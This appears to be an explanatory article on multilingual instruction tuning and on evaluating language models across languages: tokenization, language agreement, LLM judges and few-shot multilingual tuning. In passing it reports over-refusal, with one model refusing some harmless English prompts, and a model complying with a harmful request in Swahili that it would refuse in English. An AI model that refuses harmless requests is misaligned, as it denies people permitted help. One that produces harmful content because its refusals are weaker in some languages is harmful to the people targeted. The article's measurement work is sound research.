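# Multilingual Instruction Tuning and Cross-Lingual Self-Training: Aligning Language Models Across Languages

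## How language models learn several languages and learn to behave

Multilingual instruction tuning trains a language model to follow instructions in several languages. Cross-lingual self-training methods have a model find or generate its own training data across languages, so that people have to write or translate less of it. Both aim to make chat assistants behave more consistently across languages. Developers mostly use English examples to teach these assistants to answer helpfully and refuse harmful requests, and the resulting behaviour carries over unevenly to other languages. An assistant may give a worse answer to the same question in Swahili than in English, or help with a request in Swahili that it refuses in English.

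### Pretraining on mostly English text

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece. In pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage, developers run the network over a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. They repeatedly adjust the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the piece that actually came next slightly more probable. They don't have to label the text or mark its language. To predict Swahili well, the network must learn Swahili words and grammar, and many of the facts that Swahili texts contain. Pretraining produces a base model.

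Languages have very unequal shares of that text. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, gives a rough picture. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of models' command of 30 languages, puts English at 41% of the pages in a 2026 crawl and German, the next largest of the 30, at 6%. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers and 0.010% of the pages. Swahili has more than 100 million speakers and a similar share, according to *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026). Researchers call a language low-resource when a model's training data contains little text in it, however many people speak it. Icelandic, with 370,000 speakers, has almost four times Tagalog's share. The figures for languages in non-Latin scripts are probably somewhat too low, because the software that identifies languages misses some of their pages.

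Training collections can contain a higher share of English than the web does. About 90% of the pretraining text of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, was English. Most developers don't publish this figure, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated it. They had each model generate 100,000 passages without a prompt, identified the language of each passage, and used the resulting proportions as an estimate of the pretraining mix. In the models they compared, the estimated share of English was well above its share of Common Crawl. They could check the method on Llama 2, where the estimated ranking of languages agreed fairly well with the published one (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two model sizes). That check supports the order of the languages more than their exact percentages.

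Language models usually do worse in languages that make up a small share of web text. Burkert and colleagues had models translate English sentences into another language and back, then scored how much of the meaning survived. The scores rose with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl (a correlation of 0.86), although the disadvantage for low-resource languages has been shrinking with successive model releases. Takase and Honda found a gap in mathematics too. On school word problems translated from English, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B solved 95.6% in English and 74.4% in Swahili, while Google's Gemma-3-27B solved 96.0% and 84.4%. The two models are nearly equal in English but ten points apart in Swahili, so a language's share of web text alone doesn't determine how well a given model handles it.

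A language's share of the training data may also matter less than the amount of text in that language. In one experiment, *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) kept the amount of non-English text fixed and added more English. The other languages' share fell, but their results barely changed in models with 3 billion parameters.

Training on text in one language can also improve a model's ability in another, an effect called cross-lingual transfer. Some skills and knowledge seem to transfer better than others. Takase and Honda compared models on Japanese versions of general tests, such as mathematics, and on questions about Japanese culture. Scores on the general tests rose with the total computation used in training, whatever the language of the text, while scores on the cultural questions rose with the computation used on Japanese text. Each trend accounted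 for only about 60% of the variation between models, but both fit the idea that arithmetic transfers more readily than local knowledge.

### Tokens

A language model reads and predicts text in pieces called tokens. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word, a single character or, in a script that the vocabulary covers poorly, part of a character.

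Most developers build that vocabulary by byte-pair encoding or a variant of it. The procedure starts from single characters, merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) gives the example of the phrase "she shakes shoes". First "s" and "h" merge into "sh", then "sh" merges with the space before it, then "e" and "s" merge into "es". "Shoes" is then three tokens: "sh" with its space, "o" and "es". If the sample is mostly English, the merges mostly produce English words and word parts, and text in other languages, particularly in other scripts, breaks into many small fragments.

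Churchill and Skiena measured the effect on sentences with professional translations, dividing the number of tokens in each language by the number in English. With the tokenizer of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the ratio was 1.59 for Hindi, 5.91 for Amharic and 8.10 for Shan, a language of Myanmar. With OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, the ratio for Hindi was 7.51, so newer vocabularies have narrowed the gap considerably for some large languages. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) found the same trend among more recent tokenizers. On the same Hindi text, a token of Google's Gemma 3 covers 5.5 times as many bytes as a token of GPT-2. Burkert and colleagues estimate that one Khmer text can still cost about six times as much to process with one company's tokenizer as with another's.

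This fragmentation raises users' costs, because companies charge by the token, and reduces how much text a model can take in at once. It is harder to establish whether it also makes the answers worse. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages. Languages with more tokens per word had lower accuracy in all 50 combinations of model and subject, though only 12 of these trends remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Languages with little training text also tend to be tokenized poorly, and the study did not separate the effects of the two.

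### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. After "How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?", it may write three more household questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

Instruction tuning changes this by training the base model further on pairs of instructions and good responses. One pair might combine the question about wax with the response "Let the wax harden, scrape off what you can, then iron the cloth between sheets of paper towel." Much as before, the training raises the probability of each token of the response, given the instruction and the tokens so far. A few thousand varied pairs can be enough to make a model answer new questions instead of extending them. Instruction tuning is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

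Preference optimisation usually comes next. It uses two responses to the same request and a judgement, from a person or another model, about which is better. Suppose a user asks for a text message that will trick a stranger into revealing a bank PIN. One response declines and offers to explain how to recognise such messages. The other supplies the message. The judge marks the refusal as better, and training shifts probability towards it and away from the alternative. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), does so by minimising this quantity:

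$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_w$ is the better response and $y_l$ is the worse one. $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, and $\pi_0$ is the probability assigned by a frozen copy from before this stage. The bracket measures how far the model has moved towards the better response, relative to the worse one, since the stage began. The function $\sigma$ maps this to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how closely training holds the model to its starting point.

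Developers call these later stages post-training. *English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training as still mostly centered on English. In most languages, then, how helpful an assistant is and what it refuses to do depend heavily on cross-lingual transfer.

### Two meanings of alignment

In AI safety, an aligned model is one that behaves as intended, which includes helping, being honest and refusing what it should refuse. Researchers who work on multilingual models often use "alignment" to describe how a model represents different languages internally. Each layer of a network turns text into vectors, long lists of numbers that the next layer uses in its computation. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) defines representation alignment as inputs with the same meaning in different languages having similar vectors.

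A model can represent a request similarly in two languages and still respond differently. Suppose a user sends the request for the PIN message in Swahili, and its vectors in the model's middle layers lie close to those of the English version. The representations are aligned for this request, yet the model refuses the English version and writes the fraudulent message for the Swahili one. A refusal depends on what later layers compute from the vectors, and English examples shaped that computation. Small remaining differences between the vectors could be enough to prevent a refusal in Swahili.

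This is an illustration, and real models may not keep Swahili so close to English. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports weaker similarity to English for Swahili than for high-resource languages. Models do behave differently in the two languages. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 169 of 4,900 harmless English prompts about social groups and none of the Swahili versions. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model complying with a harmful request in coherent Swahili. The cause is less clear. Zhang and colleagues found that a small open model's English and Swahili computations diverged gradually through the layers, which suggests that the representations differed too.

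Better evidence for the separation comes from harmless questions in other languages. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada. When they converted the vectors of the middle layers into words, they found "Ottawa", but the final output was the Chinese for "Toronto". Across many such questions, the cosine similarity between English vectors and those of other languages peaked at around 0.8 in the middle layers (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). Because the shared form of the questions could explain that figure, Wang and colleagues also compared questions about different facts, such as the capitals of Canada and Spain. In the later middle layers, similarity fell for these but stayed high for translations of the same question, so the vectors there encoded the particular fact.

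A model can similarly respond in the wrong language. In *LinguaMap*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) compared representations of English with those of Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Similarity rose in the early layers, held through the middle ones and declined near the output. Yet when the instructions and the question were in the same language, Qwen3-32B kept to that language in only 45% of its responses to exam-style questions, compared with 66% for mathematics and 81% for reading comprehension. *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (2025) suggests that similar representations may be necessary but not sufficient for consistent answers across languages. A training method that brings representations closer together therefore still needs a separate test of the model's behavior.

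### Two starting points

Work on cross-lingual self-training builds on the finding that a multilingual model can represent a sentence and its translation with similar vectors, even without training on parallel data (texts paired with their translations). *Cross-lingual Retrieval for Iterative Self-Supervised Training* (Tran, Tang and colleagues, 2020) began with mBART, a model pretrained on 25 languages without such data. For a sentence in one language, the closest vector among about 2,250 sentences in another belonged to the correct translation 57% of the time on average, against 0.04% for random guessing. The model could therefore find translation pairs in separate collections of text, a process called mining. Training on those pairs improved the model, which then found better pairs for the next round. The model got better at translating and at retrieving matching sentences. mBART was not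 an assistant, and the experiments did not test instruction following.

The other starting point is research on teaching models to follow instructions in several languages. In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) tuned Google's PaLM 2 on several thousand English instructions and responses, then replaced about 1% of them with examples in other languages. These examples, about 40 spread over 11 languages, clearly improved the model's responses in those languages. In a related experiment, the model also improved in languages that were absent from the tuning data but present in its pretraining data. The test instructions were open-ended requests like those people send to a chatbot, and another language model compared the responses.

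Neither study tested safety. A model that translates better may still not follow an instruction in Swahili, and a model that follows instructions well could even be more useful to someone who gives it harmful ones.

A developer who wants to adapt an English-trained assistant to a language with little data must decide what to train, what data to train it on, and how to check that the training worked. Automatic grading only partly helps with the check. Zhang and colleagues tested the model they used as a judge on English posts and on machine translations of those posts into Swahili. It recognised sources of stress with 90% accuracy in English and 82% in Swahili. Some of that drop may come from bad translations, which are also a problem in training data.

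## Measuring behaviour in each language before and after training

To find out whether training helped in Swahili, a developer gives the model the same Swahili requests before and after and compares the responses. The developer first checks whether the responses are in Swahili, which is the easiest check, and then assesses their quality and how the model handles harmful requests.

### Language agreement

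Language agreement is the share of responses written in the language of the request. Developers measure it with language identification software, usually a small classifier trained on texts labelled by language. One common program, fastText, averages learned vectors for the words and short letter sequences in a text, then uses the average to compute a probability for each language. It is fast, and it is accurate on full sentences but less accurate on very short texts and closely related languages.

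Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, used "language confusion" to mean responding wholly or partly in the wrong language. They used fastText to identify the language of each line of more than four words, and passed a response only if all those lines were in the right language. A separate check looked for stray English words in languages with non-Latin scripts. With requests in 15 languages, Meta's Llama 3 70B passed the line check 46% of the time on average, and never in Korean. Its successor, Llama 3.1, passed 99% of the time, but 81% when an English instruction asked for a response in another language. The 15 languages included Hindi and Indonesian but none from sub-Saharan Africa.

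*Language Confusion Gate* (2025) later examined the points in a response where Alibaba's Qwen3-8B might have switched language. A token from the wrong language was the most probable one 57% of the time, but a token from the right language was among the top three 99% of the time. So when the model ranked a wrong-language token first, a right-language token was almost always second or third.

Models can answer in the wrong language much more often when questions are harder. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) gave models mathematics problems at four levels of difficulty and told them to reason and answer in the language of the problem. On Swahili problems, a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek gave 85% of its answers in Swahili at the easiest level and 2% at the next. Its accuracy rose from 4.5% to 36%, probably because it had switched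 to a language it handled better. A larger Qwen3 model gave at least 90% of its answers in the right language at the hardest level, in all eight languages. *UrduBench* (2026) reports that models with higher language agreement in Urdu were also more accurate. This is compatible with the Swahili result, because *UrduBench* compared different models on the same problems rather than one model across difficulty levels. A test made only of easy requests could miss a drop like the one in Swahili.

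A quality score can take language agreement into account. In *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023) multiplied quality by language agreement on a sentence simplification task, so a quality score of 40 at 50% agreement counts as 20. This can penalise a model twice if the quality measure already marks down answers in the wrong language. For open-ended requests, they instead gave the lowest grade to each response in the wrong language, because their automatic grader sometimes overlooked the mistake. Grading each response separately avoids the double penalty. With either method, it helps to report language agreement separately, because a combined score of 20 could reflect a quality score of 40 at 50% agreement or 20 at full agreement.

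High language agreement doesn't mean the answers make sense. For languages that were rare in Llama 2's pretraining data, such as Icelandic, Kew and colleagues found responses that looked convincing at first and passed language identification but were mostly nonsense.

### Side-by-side comparison

For open-ended requests there is no single correct answer to check against. Researchers therefore often show two models' responses to an LLM judge, a language model that decides which is better. Shaham and colleagues used 617 instructions and showed each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. A response wins if the judge picks it both times. If the judge's choice changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie. A win scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. A model with 200 wins, 150 ties and 267 losses would score

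$$\frac{200 + 0.5 \times 150}{617} = 44.6\%$$

Shaham and colleagues compared each model with one tuned entirely on the language being tested. A score of 50% means only that the two models are level. The 95% confidence interval is about 3.4 points either way, so this model is probably worse than the one it was compared with. The natural way to find out whether training helped is to compare the model with the same model before training.

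Reversing the order of the responses matters because many judges favour one position. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve judges in seven languages. On average, 65% of verdicts stayed the same when the order changed, from 31% for a small Qwen model to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4. The judges chose whichever response came first in both orders in 15% of cases, and whichever came second in 4%. A judge that always chose the first response would produce 617 ties and a score of 50%, the same score as two equally good models would get. The number of ties should therefore appear next to the score.

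Judges also tend to prefer longer responses. In the same tests, they picked the longer response 65% of the time, compared with 60% for people. On overall quality, the gap between judges and people appeared mainly when one response was at least twice as long as the other. If tuning makes a model wordier, some of its apparent improvement may come from the judges' preference for length.

Comparing pairs of responses still seems to work better than grading them one at a time. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) collected native speakers' ratings of responses in 47 language varieties. GPT-4.1's grades matched the speakers' ratings on which response was better, or whether the two were equal, in 42% of cases when it graded each response alone and 59% when it graded both together.

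### Attack success rate and over-refusal

Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The most informative harmless requests resemble harmful ones. For example, someone who wants to warn a relative might ask how scammers obtain bank PINs.

The attack success rate and the over-refusal rate are each easy to improve at the expense of the other. For example, a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 refused no harmless Swahili prompts. This could reflect either good judgement or weak refusal training in Swahili, because a model that refuses nothing would get the same result.

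In low-resource languages a third outcome complicates both numbers: the model may not produce a usable answer at all. Suppose that a developer tests 200 harmful requests in Swahili before and after general instruction tuning, with these invented results:

| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 40 | 60 |
| Refusal | 80 | 120 |
| Unintelligible or off topic | 80 | 20 |

The model has become better at Swahili, but its tendency to refuse has not changed. Among intelligible, relevant responses, one third are harmful both before and after training. The attack success rate rises from 20% to 30%, which suggests the model is less safe, even though the refusal rate also rises, from 40% to 60%. Counting unusable responses shows that both rates rise because more of the model's responses are intelligible and relevant.

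Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a joint exercise by several governments' AI safety institutes. Automated graders scored the safety and relevance of responses in ten languages and flagged outright refusals. People then reviewed the responses and the graders' work in each language.

Side-by-side comparison works poorly for measuring safety because most pairs of responses are equally safe. The annotators in *PRIMEAPE* rated 95% of pairs as ties on safety. In Yoruba, three of the judges almost always picked a winner and matched the annotators only 6% of the time. Labelling each response separately avoids this problem.

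### How far to trust an LLM judge

Some LLM judges give different verdicts on the same content in different languages. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) gave five models parallel versions of reference answers in 25 languages, all correct by construction, and asked whether each was correct. Consistency across languages, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement), averaged about 0.3 and was particularly low in low-resource languages. Larger models and models with more multilingual training were not reliably more consistent.

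The average kappa makes some judges look less consistent across languages than they are. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the correct answers on a reading test, yet its kappa was 0.14. At that acceptance rate, verdicts in two languages would match about 95% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.14 means they matched about 96% of the time. The inconsistency is more serious in mathematics, where GPT-4o accepted 85% of the correct answers with a kappa of 0.24, so its verdicts in two languages differed on roughly one problem in five.

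Newer tests still find differences. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), one judge's kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.55 across six datasets. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026), GPT-4.1 Mini picked the better of two responses 79% of the time in English and 73% in Chinese. The best judge, from DeepSeek, scored 91% and 88%. Chinese has far more training text than Swahili, so the gaps may be larger for low-resource languages.

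A judge can be consistent and still wrong, so comparing its verdicts with people's is the more important test. Shaham and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human annotators on 79.5% of comparisons in English and 75% in Hebrew, but they didn't report a figure for Swahili, one of their test languages. In *PRIMEAPE*, the five best judges agreed with each other more (a kappa of 0.46) than with people (0.28). On 9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator disagreed. A majority vote among them was no better than the best single judge, so adding judges is a poor substitute for native speakers. Some of the disagreement may be human error, because only one annotator labelled each pair, though a second person reviewed the label.

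The size and direction of the errors vary with the language and the task:

- On whether a response is harmful, agreement can be high. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), two people agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% and 97% of a sample covering ten languages. The choice of judge still affected the results: switching to Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised one model's measured attack success rate from 6.6% to 9.7%. In the joint government exercise, judges differed from human experts most in Japanese and Telugu, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). Japanese is a high-resource language, so a large amount of training text doesn't guarantee a reliable judge.
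- A judge does better when it has a correct text to compare with. In *WAXAL* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored how well a model's output preserved the meaning of a reference text. Its scores correlated with native speakers' at 0.74 in Akan and 0.68 in Amharic, on about 50 examples each.
- On the quality of teaching materials in ten African languages, native speakers mostly gave higher scores than GPT-5.2 did, with larger discrepancies in Yoruba and Zulu, as *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) reports. Earlier research on GPT-4 found a bias towards scores that were too high, so no single correction would work for every judge.
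- Grammar is a weak point. Burkert and colleagues asked more than 50 models whether sentences contained errors. The best reached a correlation of only 0.36 with the right answers, and the models tended to accept ungrammatical text. Linguists had picked the sentences for their difficulty, so models probably catch more of the ordinary mistakes.

Many researchers don't compare LLM judges with people in the languages where that comparison is most needed. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used LLM judges. In 23, the researchers checked the judge against people or known answers in at least one language, but sometimes that language was English. Eight reported no reliability check of any kind, and three of those covered low-resource languages.

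### Translated test questions

Most multilingual tests were first written in English, and translating them makes them comparable across languages but keeps their subject matter. A model can correctly answer a Swahili translation of a question about American law without knowing anything about Kenya or Tanzania. Researchers have documented this cultural bias in translations of MMLU, a popular exam-style test, and built a revised version called Global MMLU. Marchisio and colleagues removed questions about American presidents, national parks and brands from their test, partly because correct answers contained English names that their software wrongly flagged as language confusion.

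The method of translation affects scores too. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models the same questions translated by people and by a language model. The models scored higher on the machine translation in all 23 combinations of test and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. On a reading test, they scored 15.3 points lower in Tamil than in English with the human translation, and 6.2 points lower with the machine translation. Du and colleagues suggest that machine translations are easier for models because they stay closer to the English wording. A test translated by a language model can therefore make the gap between English and Tamil look much smaller than it is for people who write ordinary Tamil.

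The alternative is localised prompts, which people rewrite around local places, customs and events. For *MENLO*, native speakers translated templates, such as a question about preparing for a holiday, and filled in a holiday from their own region. Localised prompts are harder to compare directly between languages, so a test needs both kinds.

### Sample size

Tests in low-resource languages are often small. If a model answers about half of $n$ questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy $p$ is approximately

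$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A popular set of translated mathematics problems has 250 per language. With $n = 250$ and an accuracy of $p = 0.5$, the 95% margin of error is 6.2 points either way, so a difference of three or four points between two models may be due to chance.

Testing a model on the same questions before and after training can make the comparison more precise, because only the answers that changed matter. Suppose the number correct out of 250 rises from 125 to 138, a gain of 5.2 points. If 17 answers became right and 4 became wrong, the interval around the gain is about 3.5 points either way, and the improvement is probably real. If 40 became right and 27 became wrong, the interval is about 6.4 points either way and includes zero. Publishing both counts lets readers calculate the interval.

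Rare events need larger samples. If none of 100 harmful requests succeeds, the true attack success rate could still be about 3%.

### A minimal test plan for one language

These methods can be combined into a fairly small test. The sample sizes are a compromise between precision and cost.

1. Before training, native speakers prepare 250 ordinary requests, 200 harmful ones and 200 harmless ones that resemble them. About half should be careful translations from English and half localised prompts, and the ordinary requests should include some difficult ones. All of them also need English versions, to show whether training changed the model's behaviour in English.
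2. The developer runs the model on every request before and after training, with the same settings, and measures language agreement separately for easy and difficult requests.
3. An LLM judge from a different company than the model compares the two responses to each ordinary request, in both orders. The developer reports wins, ties and losses, along with the average length of the responses. With 250 requests, the score is accurate to about 5 points either way.
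4. The judge labels each response to the other 400 requests as a harmful answer, a refusal, a safe and relevant answer, or unusable. From these labels the developer calculates attack success rate, over-refusal and the share of unusable responses, in both languages.
5. At least two native speakers independently assess 100 of the ordinary pairs and 100 of the safety responses, without knowing which model wrote what or what the judge decided. The safety sample should include examples of every label.

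Native speakers also need to check the requests. A translated request should sound like something a person would type, and a harmful request should still be harmful. If the translation makes it vague or innocent, the model can pass without refusing anything.

Human readers first check the responses for text in a closely related language and fluent-looking nonsense, both of which software misses. They then judge grammar, tone and local facts. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026), Estonian readers found machine-written customer service dialogues logically coherent but too formal, with phrases that seemed translated from English. An automatic judge may not detect these problems with tone and phrasing.

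How often the two native speakers agree on the pairs they both rate gives a standard for the judge. If they agree with each other on 85% of pairs and with the judge on 80%, the judge's scores on the full set are probably usable. If they agree with the judge on only 60%, the developer should rely on the human ratings and accept wider margins of error. With 100 pairs, an agreement rate of 80% is accurate only to within about 8 percentage points.

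Human evaluation is affordable for many projects. Annotators for *PRIMEAPE* took about 12 minutes per comparison, including written reasons on five criteria, and earned an average of $25 an hour. At that rate, two people could each compare 100 pairs in 40 hours of work in total, for about $1,000. For *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), three native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, rated 100 texts with acceptable agreement. However, the texts came from several models, with only 9 to 23 from each, too few to compare the models reliably. A developer with a similar budget would do better to spend it on comparing two versions of one model.

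## Adding a few examples in other languages

In 2024, two research groups independently published experiments on how much of an instruction tuning set has to be in languages other than English. Both kept the size of the set fixed, replaced some of the English examples with examples in other languages, and found that replacing even a small share had a large effect. Shaham and colleagues used PaLM 2-S, from a family of Google models pretrained on hundreds of languages. Kew and colleagues used models pretrained mostly on English, chiefly the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2.

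### Forty examples in PaLM 2

Shaham and colleagues combined 1,000 instruction-response pairs from LIMA, a carefully selected English collection, with 3,640 from OpenAssistant, in which crowdworkers wrote both the requests and the assistant's replies. A typical request is "How to keep a dog hydrated?" They translated all 4,640 pairs with Google Translate into Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Estonian, Finnish, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian, Russian, Spanish and Swahili, so every language had the same content.

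The researchers first tuned twelve models, each on one language. In the side-by-side comparisons, they used each of these models as the baseline for its language, so a score of 50% means that a model did as well as the one tuned only on that language. To check that the baselines were good enough, native speakers rated 50 responses each in English, Spanish, Russian and Hebrew. The ratings were similar to or better than those published for LIMA in English. Swahili responses were not checked this way.

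Tuning on any one language improved the responses in the others. English gave the best average, and Italian and Spanish also did well. Hindi gave the lowest average, yet the model tuned on it scored over 30% in 9 of the 11 other languages. A model at 30% is clearly worse than the standard but far from useless, since it could have tied 60% of the comparisons and lost the rest.

Shaham and colleagues then spread a chosen percentage of the examples evenly over all 12 languages and left the rest in English. Each example appeared once, in one language. At 1%, only 40 examples were not in English, three or four per language, but they considerably raised the average score in the other languages. Larger shares added less and lowered the English score. When all 12 languages had equal shares, the model matched or beat the single-language standard in 8 of them, although it had one twelfth as many examples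 in each.

Forty examples are quick to write, but training repeats them many times. The full run had 2,000 steps of 128 examples each, equivalent to about 55 passes through the data. On average, each step therefore included about one example that was not in English. (The final model may have had fewer passes, because Shaham and colleagues kept the version that did best on a separate development set.)

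Scores also improved in unseen languages. In another experiment, the mix contained only English, Arabic, Finnish, Italian, Russian and Swahili. Replacing 1% of the English examples again raised scores, including in Czech, Estonian, Hebrew, Hindi, Spanish and Chinese, which were absent from the mix but present in PaLM 2's pretraining data. Shaham and colleagues then divided a fixed number of examples equally among one to six languages, adding the languages in three different orders. The average score in unseen languages rose to almost 50% by the fourth language and then levelled off.

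They had less success in predicting which languages are good to tune on. Among seven Slavic languages, neither a shared script nor mutual intelligibility seemed to matter much. Tuning on Croatian or Czech, which use Latin letters, helped with Russian more than tuning on Serbian did, although Serbian and Russian both use Cyrillic. A language's share of PaLM 2's pretraining documents correlated only weakly (0.22) with how well tuning on it transferred to other languages. With 11 languages, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.7, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible. The correlation also concerns only the language of the tuning data, not whether a model needs a lot of Swahili pretraining text to answer well in Swahili. The experiments with Llama 2 bear more directly on that question.

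### Two or three languages in Llama 2

Kew and colleagues began with 3,200 English conversations from OpenAssistant. They replaced 200 of them with Spanish conversations, then another 200 with Russian ones, and continued with German, Chinese and French:

| Languages in the mix | English examples | Other examples | Share not in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 3,200 | 0 | 0% |
| Spanish added | 3,000 | 200 | 6.25% |
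| Russian added | 2,800 | 400 | 12.5% |
| German added | 2,600 | 600 | 18.75% |
| Chinese added | 2,400 | 800 | 25% |
| French added | 2,200 | 1,000 | 31.25% |

They tested each model on 300 translated chatbot requests. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6, and any response in the wrong language automatically got a 1. Adding Spanish clearly improved the grades in high- and medium-resource languages, with little difference between languages in the training mix and unseen ones. The grades levelled off once Russian was added, and English grades did not change.

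A language could benefit even if it had very little pretraining text. Slovenian made up about 0.01% of Llama 2's pretraining data, or roughly 0.2 billion tokens, yet the model's performance in Slovenian still improved on a sentence simplification task, in much the same pattern as for the chatbot requests. But in Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, which were too rare to appear in Meta's published figures, the responses were mostly nonsensical with every mix.

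In this design, adding languages also adds non-English examples. To separate the two effects, Kew and colleagues divided 400 non-English examples among more and more languages, and the grades improved with each added language. The grades improved less when they kept the languages fixed and added examples. They also tested whether the non-English conversations helped because they covered new subjects. Replacing these conversations with machine translations of the English ones made no significant difference, so the variety of languages seems to have mattered more than the variety of content.

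The main result held for three other models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave much better answers in high- and medium-resource languages, often as good as its English ones, but it still needed a second language in its tuning data. Falcon 7B, another open model, did well in French even after English-only tuning, but poorly in most languages outside a small group. Llama 3 8B, from 2024, also needed a second language, and it did much better than Llama 2 in Greek and Hindi.

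Multilingual examples slightly improved the models' ability to find an answer in a passage. They did not consistently help with multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, or with judging whether one sentence follows from another. Neither of these two tasks requires the model to write in the user's language.

### Eliciting an ability the model already has

Forty examples are too few to teach a model Finnish, so the leading interpretation is that they elicit an ability the model acquired in pretraining and signal that it should answer in the user's language. This extends the superficial alignment hypothesis, which LIMA proposed in 2023. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later tuning mainly teaches it which format to use with people. Kew and colleagues add that a few multilingual examples teach "a simple mapping between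 input and output language".

Critics have objected that "knowledge" and "abilities" are too vague for a test. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a measurable version. They define the complexity of a task $T$, given a model with parameters $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a score of at least $\delta$:

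$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The program can contain a prompt, new parameters or training examples, all of which count towards its length. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that are complex without the model have short programs with it. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but any working program gives an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that programs of 151 kilobytes or less were enough for strong results on some tasks. The best results from a base model usually required megabytes or gigabytes, so a small program elicits much but not all of what the model can do.

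In these terms, a few dozen examples should be enough to get good Italian from Llama 2, but no short tuning program should get good Icelandic from it. The results of Kew and colleagues fit this prediction, as does the comparison with Llama 3, which Meta pretrained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. With the same tuning data, Llama 3 8B did better than even Llama 2 70B in Greek and Hindi, but it remained poor in Icelandic. Kew and colleagues suspect that Llama 3's pretraining data contained much more Greek and Hindi. Meta has not published the proportions, and Llama 3's vocabulary is also four times as large, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

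*AfriqueLLM* (2026) gives more direct evidence from African languages. Continued pretraining on text that included the tested languages raised a model's overall score from about 32 to 48.6. A base model with strong multilingual pretraining transferred almost nothing to African languages left out of this training. The largest gains were in translation and knowledge-dependent tasks, so the result supports the general point about pretraining more than any claim about chatbot answers.

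Elicitation can also be tested without training. Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, began each prompt to base models with a general instruction and a few sample exchanges, translated into the user's language. GPT-4o then scored the responses from 1 to 5. In French and Spanish, the score for answering in the expected language was 4.39 without the samples, 4.87 with them and 4.94 for instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The samples closed almost 90% of the gap between the base and tuned models. Across English, French and Spanish, the samples raised the average quality score from 3.30 to 3.98, compared with 4.45 for the tuned versions, closing only about 60% of the gap. It seems to be easier to get a base model to answer in the right language than to answer well.

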